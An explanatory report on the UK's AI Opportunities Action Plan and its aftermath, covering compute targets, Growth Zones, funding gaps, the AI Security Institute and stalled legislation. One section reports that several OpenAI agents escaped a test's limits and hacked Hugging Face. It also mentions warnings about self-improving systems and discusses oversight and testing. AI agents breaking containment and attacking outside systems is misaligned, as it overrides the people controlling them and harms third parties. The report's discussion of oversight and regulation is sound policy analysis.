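# The UK government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and Keir Starmer's launch speech

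## What the government announced on 13 January 2025

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations to the UK government on how the country should build, use and profit from artificial intelligence (AI). Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the request of Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 13 January 2025 the government published Clifford's report (the plan) with its answer to each recommendation (the response). Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched both in a speech that morning. Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), wrote the response. Andy Burnham abolished the department after he replaced Starmer.

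Kyle announced the work in a written statement on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor and startup accelerator specialising in university spin-offs, and was to report in September, according to ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption*. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of cutting-edge research. On launch day Starmer made him an adviser in Downing Street. By September 2026 Clifford had taken a senior role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called that "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*,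 2026).

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three parts. Recommendations 1 to 30 concern foundations, which are compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems), data, skills and regulation. Recommendations 31 to 49 concern adoption, mostly in public services. Clifford wanted officials to look for uses of AI, test them on a small scale and spread the ones that work, a method he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". The last part is a single recommendation, number 50, which is the most interventionist. It proposes a state unit to help create British companies at the frontier, meaning makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Clifford modelled the unit on Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's development board of the 1960s. He described the reasoning behind all three parts as an "asymmetric bet", because the country still gets something for its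 investment in infrastructure and people if AI progress slows, whereas foreigners make the decisions if progress continues and the country has not invested.

### The speech

Starmer spoke at University College London, according to Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to 'turbocharge every single element'* (2025). He began with Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had collapsed from a stroke two years earlier. Her doctors used AI to help find the blood clot, and the procedure took less than three minutes. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer used her case as evidence that AI already works in ordinary hospitals, for people with no interest in the technology. He then turned to more routine uses: lesson plans, missed appointments, potholes, tax avoidance and the hours social workers spend on paperwork.

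Starmer then set out where he differed from the Conservatives. He said they had been right to found the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and promised to build on it, but added, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market." This is a bit unfair to the Conservatives. Alan Mak, the shadow science secretary, pointed out to MPs that afternoon that they had also set up an AI team inside government and a chatbot for the gov.uk website, and had announced £500 million for AI compute, though the two parties disagree about whether that money ever existed.

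Starmer then turned to national rivalry. He said some countries will make AI breakthroughs and export them, while others will buy them in, and he posed the choice as "AI maker or AI taker?", Clifford's phrase from the plan. This is the weakest step in the speech's argument. Kelly's hospital would have served her just as well with imported software, so her story supports using AI but has no bearing on whether Britain must make it. To argue for making it, Starmer relied on jobs, investment and the question of whose values would shape the technology.

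Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since modelled what would happen if foreign suppliers' AI became 25% more expensive for British firms (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*). They estimate that the country would lose about £82 billion a year in output, and that a domestic alternative would recover roughly half of that. The result depends on the demanding assumption that the domestic product would be 90% as good as the frontier one. The economists add that the alternative need not come from direct government intervention in AI development.

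Starmer promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science. In its response, published the same day, DSIT still promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models, so the order of testing and regulation was less settled than his words suggest. Starmer told public servants that officials too often pass up a large opportunity for fear of a small danger, and that the bigger danger is being left behind. He presented growth as the goal, with higher living standards and better public services to follow.

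The most quoted line of the launch, "Today's plan mainlines AI into the veins of this enterprising nation", comes from the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), and is not in the published text of the speech. It appears in the release's unsigned narrative, not in the quotations attributed to Starmer. Fortune (2025) confirms that the release went out on Sunday, the day before he spoke, and Gold Radio included the line in a story first posted that day, *UK to 'mainline AI in the veins' under new plans* (2025). After the launch, some outlets attributed the line to Starmer, including Raconteur, which wrote that he "said" it on Monday.

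### The growth figure

Ministers relied on an IMF estimate, cited in the press release, that AI can raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if the country fully embraces it. According to the press release, such gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

The 1.5 points are a maximum that depends on full adoption. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank keen on AI in government, cited the same IMF figure but said that the gains would have to spread to the wider economy and that their timing was "highly uncertain". In an April 2025 written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch conceded that the exact effect "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI".

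The estimate probably comes from IMF modelling that made the news before the 2024 election. Dorrell reported in *The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI* that the British economy could become 16% larger, mostly within the first decade. An extra 1.5% a year compounds to 16% in ten years, so the two figures match.

The IMF did not base its own forecasts on this gain. In its 2024 report on the UK, IMF staff listed AI adoption among the things that might push growth above their central projection. In May 2025, the IMF estimated the country's medium-term potential growth from all causes at 1.4% a year in *United Kingdom* (2025), the concluding statement of its yearly visit. The press release therefore suggested that AI alone could bring a gain larger than the total growth the IMF expected.

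Kyle gave MPs a smaller figure. He told them that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, had found that even adoption of digital technology by business would add 0.5% to productivity. He said this would give the Treasury £27 billion of headroom, the margin by which a government expects to meet its borrowing rules. He did not say whether he meant 0.5% a year or a one-off 0.5%. In opposition, he had told an audience at the accountants' body ICAEW that the same 0.5% would raise headroom from £13 billion to £72 billion.

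Later estimates are lower than the press release's. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, translates this into up to £38 billion of additional output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures are based on the top of the OECD range. The committee's arithmetic implies an economy of about £2.9 trillion, so the bottom of the range would be worth about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years. Ministers were using the OECD range by November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited it in another parliamentary answer.

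The IMF has also lowered its estimate. In their central case, Bellon and colleagues estimate that output would be about 8% higher after ten years, half the earlier figure of 16%. That case assumes the government has already fixed planning, energy costs and finance for growing firms. They estimate that clearer regulation and more AI specialists could together increase the gain by two thirds, which would bring it to about 13% if that held over the full ten years.

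None of this rules out 1.5 points. Published estimates of AI's ten-year effect on total factor productivity (the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain) range from under 1% to 35%, and Bellon and colleagues think current figures could prove too low if AI speeds up invention. But the press office published only the top of one range. Clifford went further, writing in the plan that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 and citing a study of Google's impact in the UK by the consultancy Public First. According to the Commons committee, the same £400 billion gain would come after ten years, at best.

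### What "agree" meant

The government agreed in full to 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations, although ministers said it had accepted them all. The press release has Starmer "agreeing to take forward all 50 recommendations", and Kyle told the Commons that the government was "accepting all 50". In the table in the UK government's response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), DSIT wrote "Agree" beside 47 recommendations and "Partially agree" beside number 13 (a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI) and number 21 (visas for graduates of top AI universities). Beside number 24, on reforming copyright law so that developers can mine text and data, DSIT gave no verdict and noted only that the government had launched a consultation. The SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) more accurately described the recommendations as "largely accepted".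 The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that some rights holders took "all 50" as a sign that the outcome of the consultation had effectively been decided.

The 47 agreements vary in how closely they match the requests. In recommendation 28, Clifford wanted the government to "require all regulators" to report annually on how they had enabled AI-driven growth, with measures such as the time they take to issue guidance and make licensing decisions. DSIT agreed, but said only that departments would "request" public reports from regulators "with significant AI activities". This drops the compulsion and the measures, and probably excludes some regulators. Clifford also proposed a fallback, a central body that could license trials of AI products despite sector rules and take on the liability, but DSIT did not respond to it. There may be a legal reason for some of this caution, since DSIT's answer to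 recommendation 26 notes that departments can issue guidance to regulators only where legislation allows.

Recommendation 42 is a milder case. Clifford called for "mandating" that government AI systems work together, reuse code and, "where possible", be open source. DSIT dropped the mandate and committed itself to interoperable, reusable and open code "whenever appropriate", in line with an existing code of practice. Its qualifier covers all three demands, whereas Clifford's covered only open-sourcing.

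Five more agreements show what tended to go missing.

| Recommendation | What Clifford requested | What DSIT undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term plan for AI infrastructure with a ten-year investment commitment | A compute strategy in spring 2025 and a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 25 | A commitment to fund regulators' AI capabilities | A review of what regulators will need, ahead of the Spending Review |
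| 36 | Pay for AI jobs in government at 75% or more of private-sector rates | To build on the hiring work of two existing digital teams |
| 39 | A service to spread successful pilots, with central funding | To "scope the development" of such a service |
| 50 | A unit, UK Sovereign AI, that can invest in companies | A "function" to help companies with sites, data, recruitment and security contacts |

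In each row, the government's response omits the money in Clifford's recommendation. The clearest example is recommendation 50. Clifford listed five things that the new unit should offer AI companies, and DSIT's list repeats four of them in nearly the same order but leaves out direct investment.

The response is also weak on dates. For twelve recommendations (30 to 32 and 36 to 44), the only date in the timeline column is for an "update" in autumn 2025, which could be just a short published statement. Nine of the twelve belong to Scan, Pilot, Scale, the core of Clifford's programme for public services. One of the twelve, the appointment of an AI lead for each of the government's missions, has a firmer date elsewhere in the table, on a list of "quick wins" due by summer 2025. DSIT gave the same answer to six recommendations on the National Data Library, a planned service for opening public-sector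 data to researchers and firms, promising to "explore" how to take each forward. Its answer to recommendation 43, that government should "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", repeats Clifford's wording as a promise.

DSIT also made firmer commitments to start on a new supercomputer, develop a framework for buying or building AI by summer 2025, and expand its AI fellowship programmes by 2026/27. It was responding on the day the plan was published, before departments knew their budgets, so "we will scope this" may have been the honest reply. Taylor Wessing (2025) expected much of the detail to follow over the year, and none of it before spring. A year later, the government claimed in a progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* to have met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 recommendations, but an agreement to explore something is easy to fulfil.

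### The missing money

Kyle presented the plan to the Commons that afternoon and took questions from MPs (Hansard, 2025). Mak complained that the response was "full of aspirational dates", with no explanation of how ministers would meet them or fund the work. He asked when Kyle would publish spending plans and which existing projects would lose funding to pay for the new ones. Another Conservative, Saqib Bhatti, asked how much money the government had set aside for its supercomputer ambitions.

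Kyle gave neither a figure and instead attacked the Conservatives' record, which returned the exchange to an older dispute. In the summer of 2024 the new government had cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Mak called this a cut. Kyle said there had been nothing to cut because his predecessors had announced the projects without allocating "a single penny", and he called the original promise "a fraud committed on the scientific community". Chris Law of the Scottish National Party asked whether Edinburgh would now get the new supercomputer. Kyle said only that he had extended the life of the university's existing machine and that a strategy would follow in spring, "fully costed, fully planned and fully funded", though he was announcing projects that day with no budget attached.

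Only part of the opposition made this complaint. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked about public trust, safeguards for the data library, digital exclusion and copyright. She raised funding only in relation to start-ups' access to it. Several Conservatives devoted their questions to copyright, and many Labour members used theirs to propose their own constituencies as sites for AI development. The large sums Kyle mentioned were private: £14 billion that companies had pledged that week and £25 billion from earlier.

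In its formal response, the government deferred decisions on funding. Under "Next steps", DSIT wrote that it would continue developing its policy as part of the work ahead of the 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury exercise that sets departments' budgets for several years. It left the AI Safety Institute's funding to the same process.

Darren Jones told Parliament in a July 2025 written answer (UK Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025) that the review gave DSIT an extra £1.2 billion for "cross-cutting digital and AI priorities". That money is for digital government as much as for Clifford's recommendations. The closest figure to a total for the plan comes from Bellon and colleagues, who in mid-2026 put the government's "current AI investment commitment" at over £2 billion and thought it modest relative to the potential benefits. They did not describe it as the cost of the 50 recommendations.

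## Computing power and data centres

### The twentyfold target

Clifford's first six recommendations concern compute. Recommendation 2 was to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The resource consists of publicly funded supercomputers that UK researchers and small firms can use for AI work. DSIT agreed, but neither the recommendation nor DSIT's answer includes a starting year. The size of the target depends heavily on that year because capacity grew tenfold in 2025.

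In a January 2026 infographic, the UK government put capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The starting year makes this much difference:

| Starting year | Capacity that year | Twentyfold target | Share reached in 2025 | Yearly growth needed, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 exaFLOPs | 40 exaFLOPs | 53% | 14% |
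| 2025 | 21 exaFLOPs | 420 exaFLOPs | 5% | 82% |

Ministers chose the harder version, which is 210 times the 2024 capacity, but they were less careful about what they counted as progress. The government's one-year progress report cited the July 2025 launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as evidence that it was "already making good" on the twentyfold promise. But Isambard-AI must account for most of the jump from 2 to 21, so it is already in the base that the government multiplies by twenty. The machine also predates the plan, since DSIT was already telling researchers in January 2025 that they would soon have access to it.

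The next addition is at Cambridge, home of the Dawn supercomputer. In January 2026 the government confirmed that it would increase capacity there sixfold by that spring. The law firm CMS put the cost at £36 million. If the 2024 total of 2 exaFLOPs included Dawn, six times Dawn's capacity is at most 12 exaFLOPs, and the national total would reach about 31, or 7% of the 2030 target of 420. Nearly all of the growth has to come later, from machines that the government had yet to switch on.

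DSIT had also promised a new facility that would "at least double" the AI Research Resource, and said it would settle the site and suppliers in 2025. The closest match is the Cambridge expansion, which probably doubles the resource's 2024 capacity but cannot double what it had in 2025.

### Cancelled projects and a late strategy

The £1.3 billion of computing projects that Labour cancelled in 2024 included £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which DSIT promised to expand six months later. By January 2026 the government had restored much of the £1.3 billion. It listed £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, £2 billion to expand compute by 2030 and up to £250 million for cloud capacity. The Edinburgh funding was £50 million less than the Conservatives had announced for the cancelled machine there. In the meantime, DSIT extended the operation of the university's existing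 supercomputer, Archer2, to November 2026.

DSIT had promised a compute strategy for spring 2025 and published it in July as the UK Compute Roadmap. The £2 billion runs only to 2030, half as long as the investment commitment Clifford had requested.

The delay affected more than one recommendation, because DSIT had answered five of the first six by pointing to the strategy. Recommendation 3 was for programme directors free to allocate public compute to particular missions, and recommendation 6 was for compute partnerships with friendly countries. The infrastructure section of the progress report mentions neither. On recommendation 5, which covers security and sustainability, the government reported a new research programme on secure AI computing and a policy of placing data centres near renewable power.

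### How an AI Growth Zone works

Recommendation 4 was to create AI Growth Zones, where the government tries to get data centres built faster by giving developers a more favourable planning regime and faster access to the grid. Planning permission and grid connections are the two steps that most often delay a data centre. To qualify, a site has to show that it can support at least 500MW of AI infrastructure, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. Developers in the Scottish and North East England zones also get cheaper electricity. A central delivery unit brokers deals over power, planning and commitments from customers to use the capacity. Private companies are expected to build the data centres.

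Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* lists support for host areas of up to £5 million per zone for local AI adoption, research and start-ups. In England, councils can also keep all the additional business rates for 25 years.

Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), became the first zone in January 2025. DSIT promised one of the country's largest AI data centres there, subject to a deal with a private partner, starting at 100MW with plans to reach 500MW. The search for a partner was to begin in spring 2025. UKAEA's *STRIDE Expression of Interest* offered investors at least 10 acres and about 100MW of steady power. *Data centre developer SUB1 enlisted* (Addison, 2025) reported that SUB1 was advising on the project by June 2025.

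Culham is attractive because it has a very large grid connection, left over from the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment that has closed. But in a 2024 notice, UKAEA put the supply at 575MW peak and only 144MW steady. That suited a fusion experiment, which draws power in short bursts, but a data centre needs power continuously. The existing supply therefore covers the first 100MW, but the promised 500MW needs much more steady power than the site had. Data Centre Review argues that grid problems cannot explain Culham's slow progress, which seems right for the first phase.

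Progress has been slow. Search Acumen, a property data firm, used a freedom of information request to count relevant planning permissions in South Oxfordshire, the district around Culham. It found eight in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. The count would miss schemes that developers may have been preparing but that had not yet entered the planning system.

Culham does have Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research announced in March 2026 and due to start running that October. Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham* describes it as "an important first step" towards the growth zone. Sunrise uses 1.4MW, and it would take about seventy more like it to fill the first phase alone. It is also part of the government's fusion strategy, not the commercial data centre that DSIT described.

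### The other four zones

The government has since named zones in North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. South Wales has made the clearest commercial progress. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has agreed to install its hardware at Vantage Data Centers' campus in Newport. This is the first customer commitment announced in that zone.

In the North East, Search Acumen counted ten relevant permissions in North Tyneside in 2025, up from four the year before. Many of those projects were in the planning system before the zone existed, so the zone can have done little to bring them about. Part of the North Wales zone's intended power supply will take longer to arrive, because the government chose the area partly for small modular reactors that nobody has built yet.

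The most ambitious site is in Lanarkshire. A ministerial statement to Parliament described 9,000 acres with enough of its own renewable energy to run up to 500MW of compute, and perhaps spare heat for a nearby hospital. Dods Political Intelligence reports that a £300 million financing package is so far paying to expand an existing data centre and build a second. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (July 2026) reported that a Guardian investigation had accused a Scottish developer, apparently the one behind the larger Lanarkshire scheme, of misrepresenting its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to the site.

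Ministers describe the zones by the investment they attract. The UK government wrote in January 2026 that the five were "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". In the Lanarkshire statement, the minister more cautiously expected "up to 15,000 jobs". In May 2026 Baroness Lloyd told peers that companies had committed the £28 billion and that delivery was under way at several sites, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). This is a fair description, but a company spends little on a commitment until it starts to build.

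### The launch-day investments

On launch day, the government announced £14 billion of private investment, of which £12 billion came from Vantage and £2 billion from Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI. Kyndryl, an IT services company, promised up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool over three years but contributed none of the £14 billion.

In its launch press release, the UK government claimed 13,250 jobs: 11,500 from Vantage, 1,000 from Kyndryl and 750 from Nscale. The total includes temporary jobs, since 500 of Nscale's are in construction and only 250 are permanent.

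Of the pledges by Vantage, Kyndryl and Nscale, Nscale's has fared worst. Vantage has a customer for its Newport campus, but that is one campus in a £12 billion national programme. Kyndryl has until early 2028 to fill its jobs in Liverpool.

Nscale planned to open a data centre in Loughton, Essex, in 2026. The project grew in September 2025, when Microsoft said it would work with Nscale to build the country's largest supercomputer, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft presented this as part of a $30 billion (£22 billion) investment in the UK.

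In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into pledges of this sort. According to the trade publication Capacity, the newspaper described the industry as "riddled" with "phantom investments", argued that some of the announced facilities might not be new investments, and said that promised jobs were unaccounted for. The Guardian found a scaffolding yard at Loughton, where Nscale was supposed to open within the year. This is good evidence that the opening date was unrealistic, but Nscale could still have been waiting for power, so it is weaker evidence that the investment was never real.

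Power turned out to be the problem at Nscale's Loughton data centre. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the site was due to get electricity by the end of 2026, but that Nscale learned the connection would not come until the 2030s. Microsoft had agreed to lease computing capacity there and confirmed on 19 October that it had withdrawn, according to *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

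Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue". It said it remained committed to Loughton, was looking for other sources of power and still had a strong relationship with Microsoft. The claim about Microsoft is credible, as Ingham reports that the two companies have $44 billion of agreements running until 2033 and are working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, but it could still do very well without ever building at Loughton.

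### Power, water and local benefit

Loughton is small compared with the growth zones. Nscale planned to start at 50MW and perhaps expand to 90MW. Running continuously at 90MW, the site would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 typical homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). At that rate, a single 500MW zone would use as much electricity as 1.75 million homes.

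DSIT responded in January 2025 with the AI Energy Council, a group of energy and AI industry leaders to be co-chaired by the science and energy secretaries. It was to advise on how much energy AI would need and how to attract investment in new sources, including small modular reactors. Its advice may help in the 2030s, but it could not give Loughton a grid connection in 2026. One of the two departments whose secretaries were to chair the council no longer exists.

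Ingham reports that contracted offers for grid connections rose from 41GW to 125GW between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80GW. Ofgem, the energy regulator, suspects that many of these projects are speculative. It has proposed that large data centres pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer, or about £119 million to £356 million for a 500MW project. They would get the money back once connected and lose it if they left the queue early.

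Much of the queue also appears speculative, judging by Ofgem's figures. Ofgem puts the fee at 2.5% to 7.5% of average project costs, which implies a cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. At that price, 80GW of data centres would cost £760 billion, about 27 times the total that ministers claim for all five growth zones. Most of that capacity will not be built. If Ofgem can remove the projects that will never go ahead, those that might will have a shorter wait. However, the consultation closed only in September 2026, and the fee was still a proposal.

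The government gave less attention to water than to electricity. Many data centres use water for cooling, and the Environment Agency classes the region around Culham as seriously water-stressed. The energy council's remit did not cover water. DSIT left sustainability in general to the compute strategy, and the steps the government reported in January 2026 concern electricity.

The objection about local benefit is that data centres cost a lot and employ few people. Dods Political Intelligence gives the example of a proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland that should create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. At the same ratio, the £28.2 billion across the zones would produce roughly 1,100 permanent on-site jobs. This is a crude extrapolation from one campus, but it suggests that most of the 15,000 jobs are in construction or elsewhere in the economy. When asked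 to break down the total by type of job, the government replied that it had made no specific assumptions about the nature or location of the indirect jobs. Without those assumptions, it is hard to know how many jobs will go to people who live near a data centre.

Ministers can point to the retained business rates and the £5 million per zone. Lanarkshire also has a 15-year local fund for training, coding clubs, charities and foodbanks. It is uncertain whether this is enough. Enterprise zones are an older policy of the same type. According to Dods Political Intelligence, a review of them by the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth did not find consistent gains in employment or falls in poverty among people living nearby.

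### A stake in frontier AI

With Recommendation 50, Clifford wanted Britain to own part of the AI frontier as well as host data centres, because data centres on British soil can run American models for American companies. In one of the few cases where the outcome went further than the response, the government eventually restored the direct investment that DSIT had dropped from his proposal. By January 2026 it had set up the Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies.

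The unit initially supported scientific data and AI chips rather than frontier models. Its first project was OpenBind, a consortium that is creating a dataset on molecular structures for AI drug discovery. In August 2026 it backed a chip start-up (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which designs advanced AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

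The choice of chips fits a wider change in policy. DSIT originally wanted the unit to support "national champions at the frontier of AI". In his January 2026 foreword to the progress report, Starmer gave it the broader aim of helping companies grow "in critical parts of the value chain". In June 2026, shortly before he left office, he announced a sovereign compute strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

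There is a good case for the change, because a few hundred million pounds might make a difference to a young chip design company but would not go far in training models that compete with the leading American ones. The government under Burnham gave the unit another £60 million in October 2026, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even with that money, the unit's lifetime budget is smaller than Nscale's losses over six months.

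## AI legislation, the safety institute and copyright

In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute (AISI). DSIT agreed. It also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body (one established by act of Parliament), neither of which Clifford had requested. The government gave spring 2025 as the date for the whole entry. By December 2026, AISI had more money, a new name and a new place in government, but ministers had not held the consultation or made AISI a statutory body.

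### How the bill faded

The idea of a law came from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). DSIT put more weight on growth. It intended the law to give companies "regulatory certainty" as well as protect the public from critical risks.

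In February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, emphasising threats such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and crime. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, complained in a March 2026 debate published by Parallel Parliament that ministers had been shifting their language from "safety" to "growth". He was right about the language, but AISI's funding did not fall. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, fulfilling the only part of the entry that Clifford had requested.

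The consultation was repeatedly delayed. One witness told a parliamentary committee that it was rumoured to have moved into the following year. The witness also expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In December 2025 a LabourList contributor blamed "competing priorities" for the absence of a bill. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister cited a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI. Two months later the Guardian reported that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed.

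AISI has since moved to the Prime Minister's office. This probably makes it easier for its staff to be heard, and Burnham has clearly been listening to them. But a prime minister can move or shrink a unit in his own office without asking Parliament, a weakness that statutory status would have fixed.

### Why ministers prefer voluntary testing

AI companies voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, and the arrangement has worked quite well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing and with attracting technical staff for less than the private sector pays. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Starmer's line about testing AI before regulating it at least described something the government was doing.

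Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the fullest case against a law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not be a legal requirement, because Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). He also argued that no single country could pass such a law. According to the Guardian, officials similarly worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

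A company could decline to sell its newest model in Britain, or it could keep selling there but stop giving AISI advance access to its models. The second seems more plausible to me because the company would lose almost nothing, but a law could prevent it by making advance access a condition of sale.

There is a little evidence on the first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has a detailed AI law. Smith takes this as a warning about regulation. But the gap is only four percentage points, and Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its delays. The EU is also a much bigger market, and companies may accept rules there that they would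 not accept from Britain. The figures suggest that a general withdrawal is unlikely but don't rule it out.

In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The example is a good one, but it works against him, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has more than a hundred experts but no such right.

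### The ten gaps

The objection to voluntary testing is that it depends on goodwill, which a company is least likely to show when it has something to hide. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data sets. In September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

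In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answered the second question. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide access before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI judges a model less safe than they do. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework.

Half of the gaps concern the period before release. Britain has no definition of the harms and risks it will accept, no legal power to obtain access to a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. It also has too little control over training, containment and internal use. The committee found that companies have no general duty to report incidents and that ministers cannot restrict or halt deployment. It wanted stronger safeguards for releases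 that cannot be reversed, particularly those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The remaining gaps are in liability and redress, and in whistleblower protection.

A British law could close some of the ten better than others. Parliament can set conditions for products sold in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, has argued in reply to Reynolds. It has much less control over how a company in California trains a model or uses it internally. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. It therefore wants an international convention as well as domestic rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misuse.

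The committee's economic argument also deserves attention, because ministers have usually treated regulation as something that slows growth. It argues that people and firms will not adopt AI they distrust, that recent incidents have damaged trust, and that controlling the risks better would therefore help the country achieve productivity gains. The committee does not estimate the size of this effect, but the argument is at least consistent with the government's own forecasts, in which nearly all the benefit comes from adoption.

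Another problem with Reynolds's argument is that if companies would end AISI's access in response to a testing law, Britain already has that access only on condition that it does not regulate. This may still be worth accepting, since AISI's findings are valuable and a law that produced worse information would not be worth losing them for. But ministers would have to give up the idea of testing first and regulating later, because the companies could make the same threat at any later date.

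### Burnham's guardrails

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", where systems might improve themselves without human direction. He had asked AISI to publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed him on the growing risks. A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, probably carried out with AI tools, had made the subject more urgent.

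Burnham proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham wants other countries to agree to these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. At home, he created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He gave no breakdown, so AISI's share is unclear.

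The first three guardrails overlap substantially with the gaps the committee identified in intervention, reporting and verification. So Burnham and the committee mostly agree about what developers should do, but differ over whether British law should require it. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "Principles are not laws" and noted that the government had refused only weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or a regulator.

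The government did not go on to promise a bill. On 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that an international agreement would come before dedicated legislation, and four days later Reynolds argued against the main provision such legislation might contain. I doubt the government can keep to this order for long, because G20 agreements are political commitments and do not bind companies. Britain would still need its own law to enforce the agreement against a developer that ignored it. Meanwhile, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm.

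### Powers through the cyber bill

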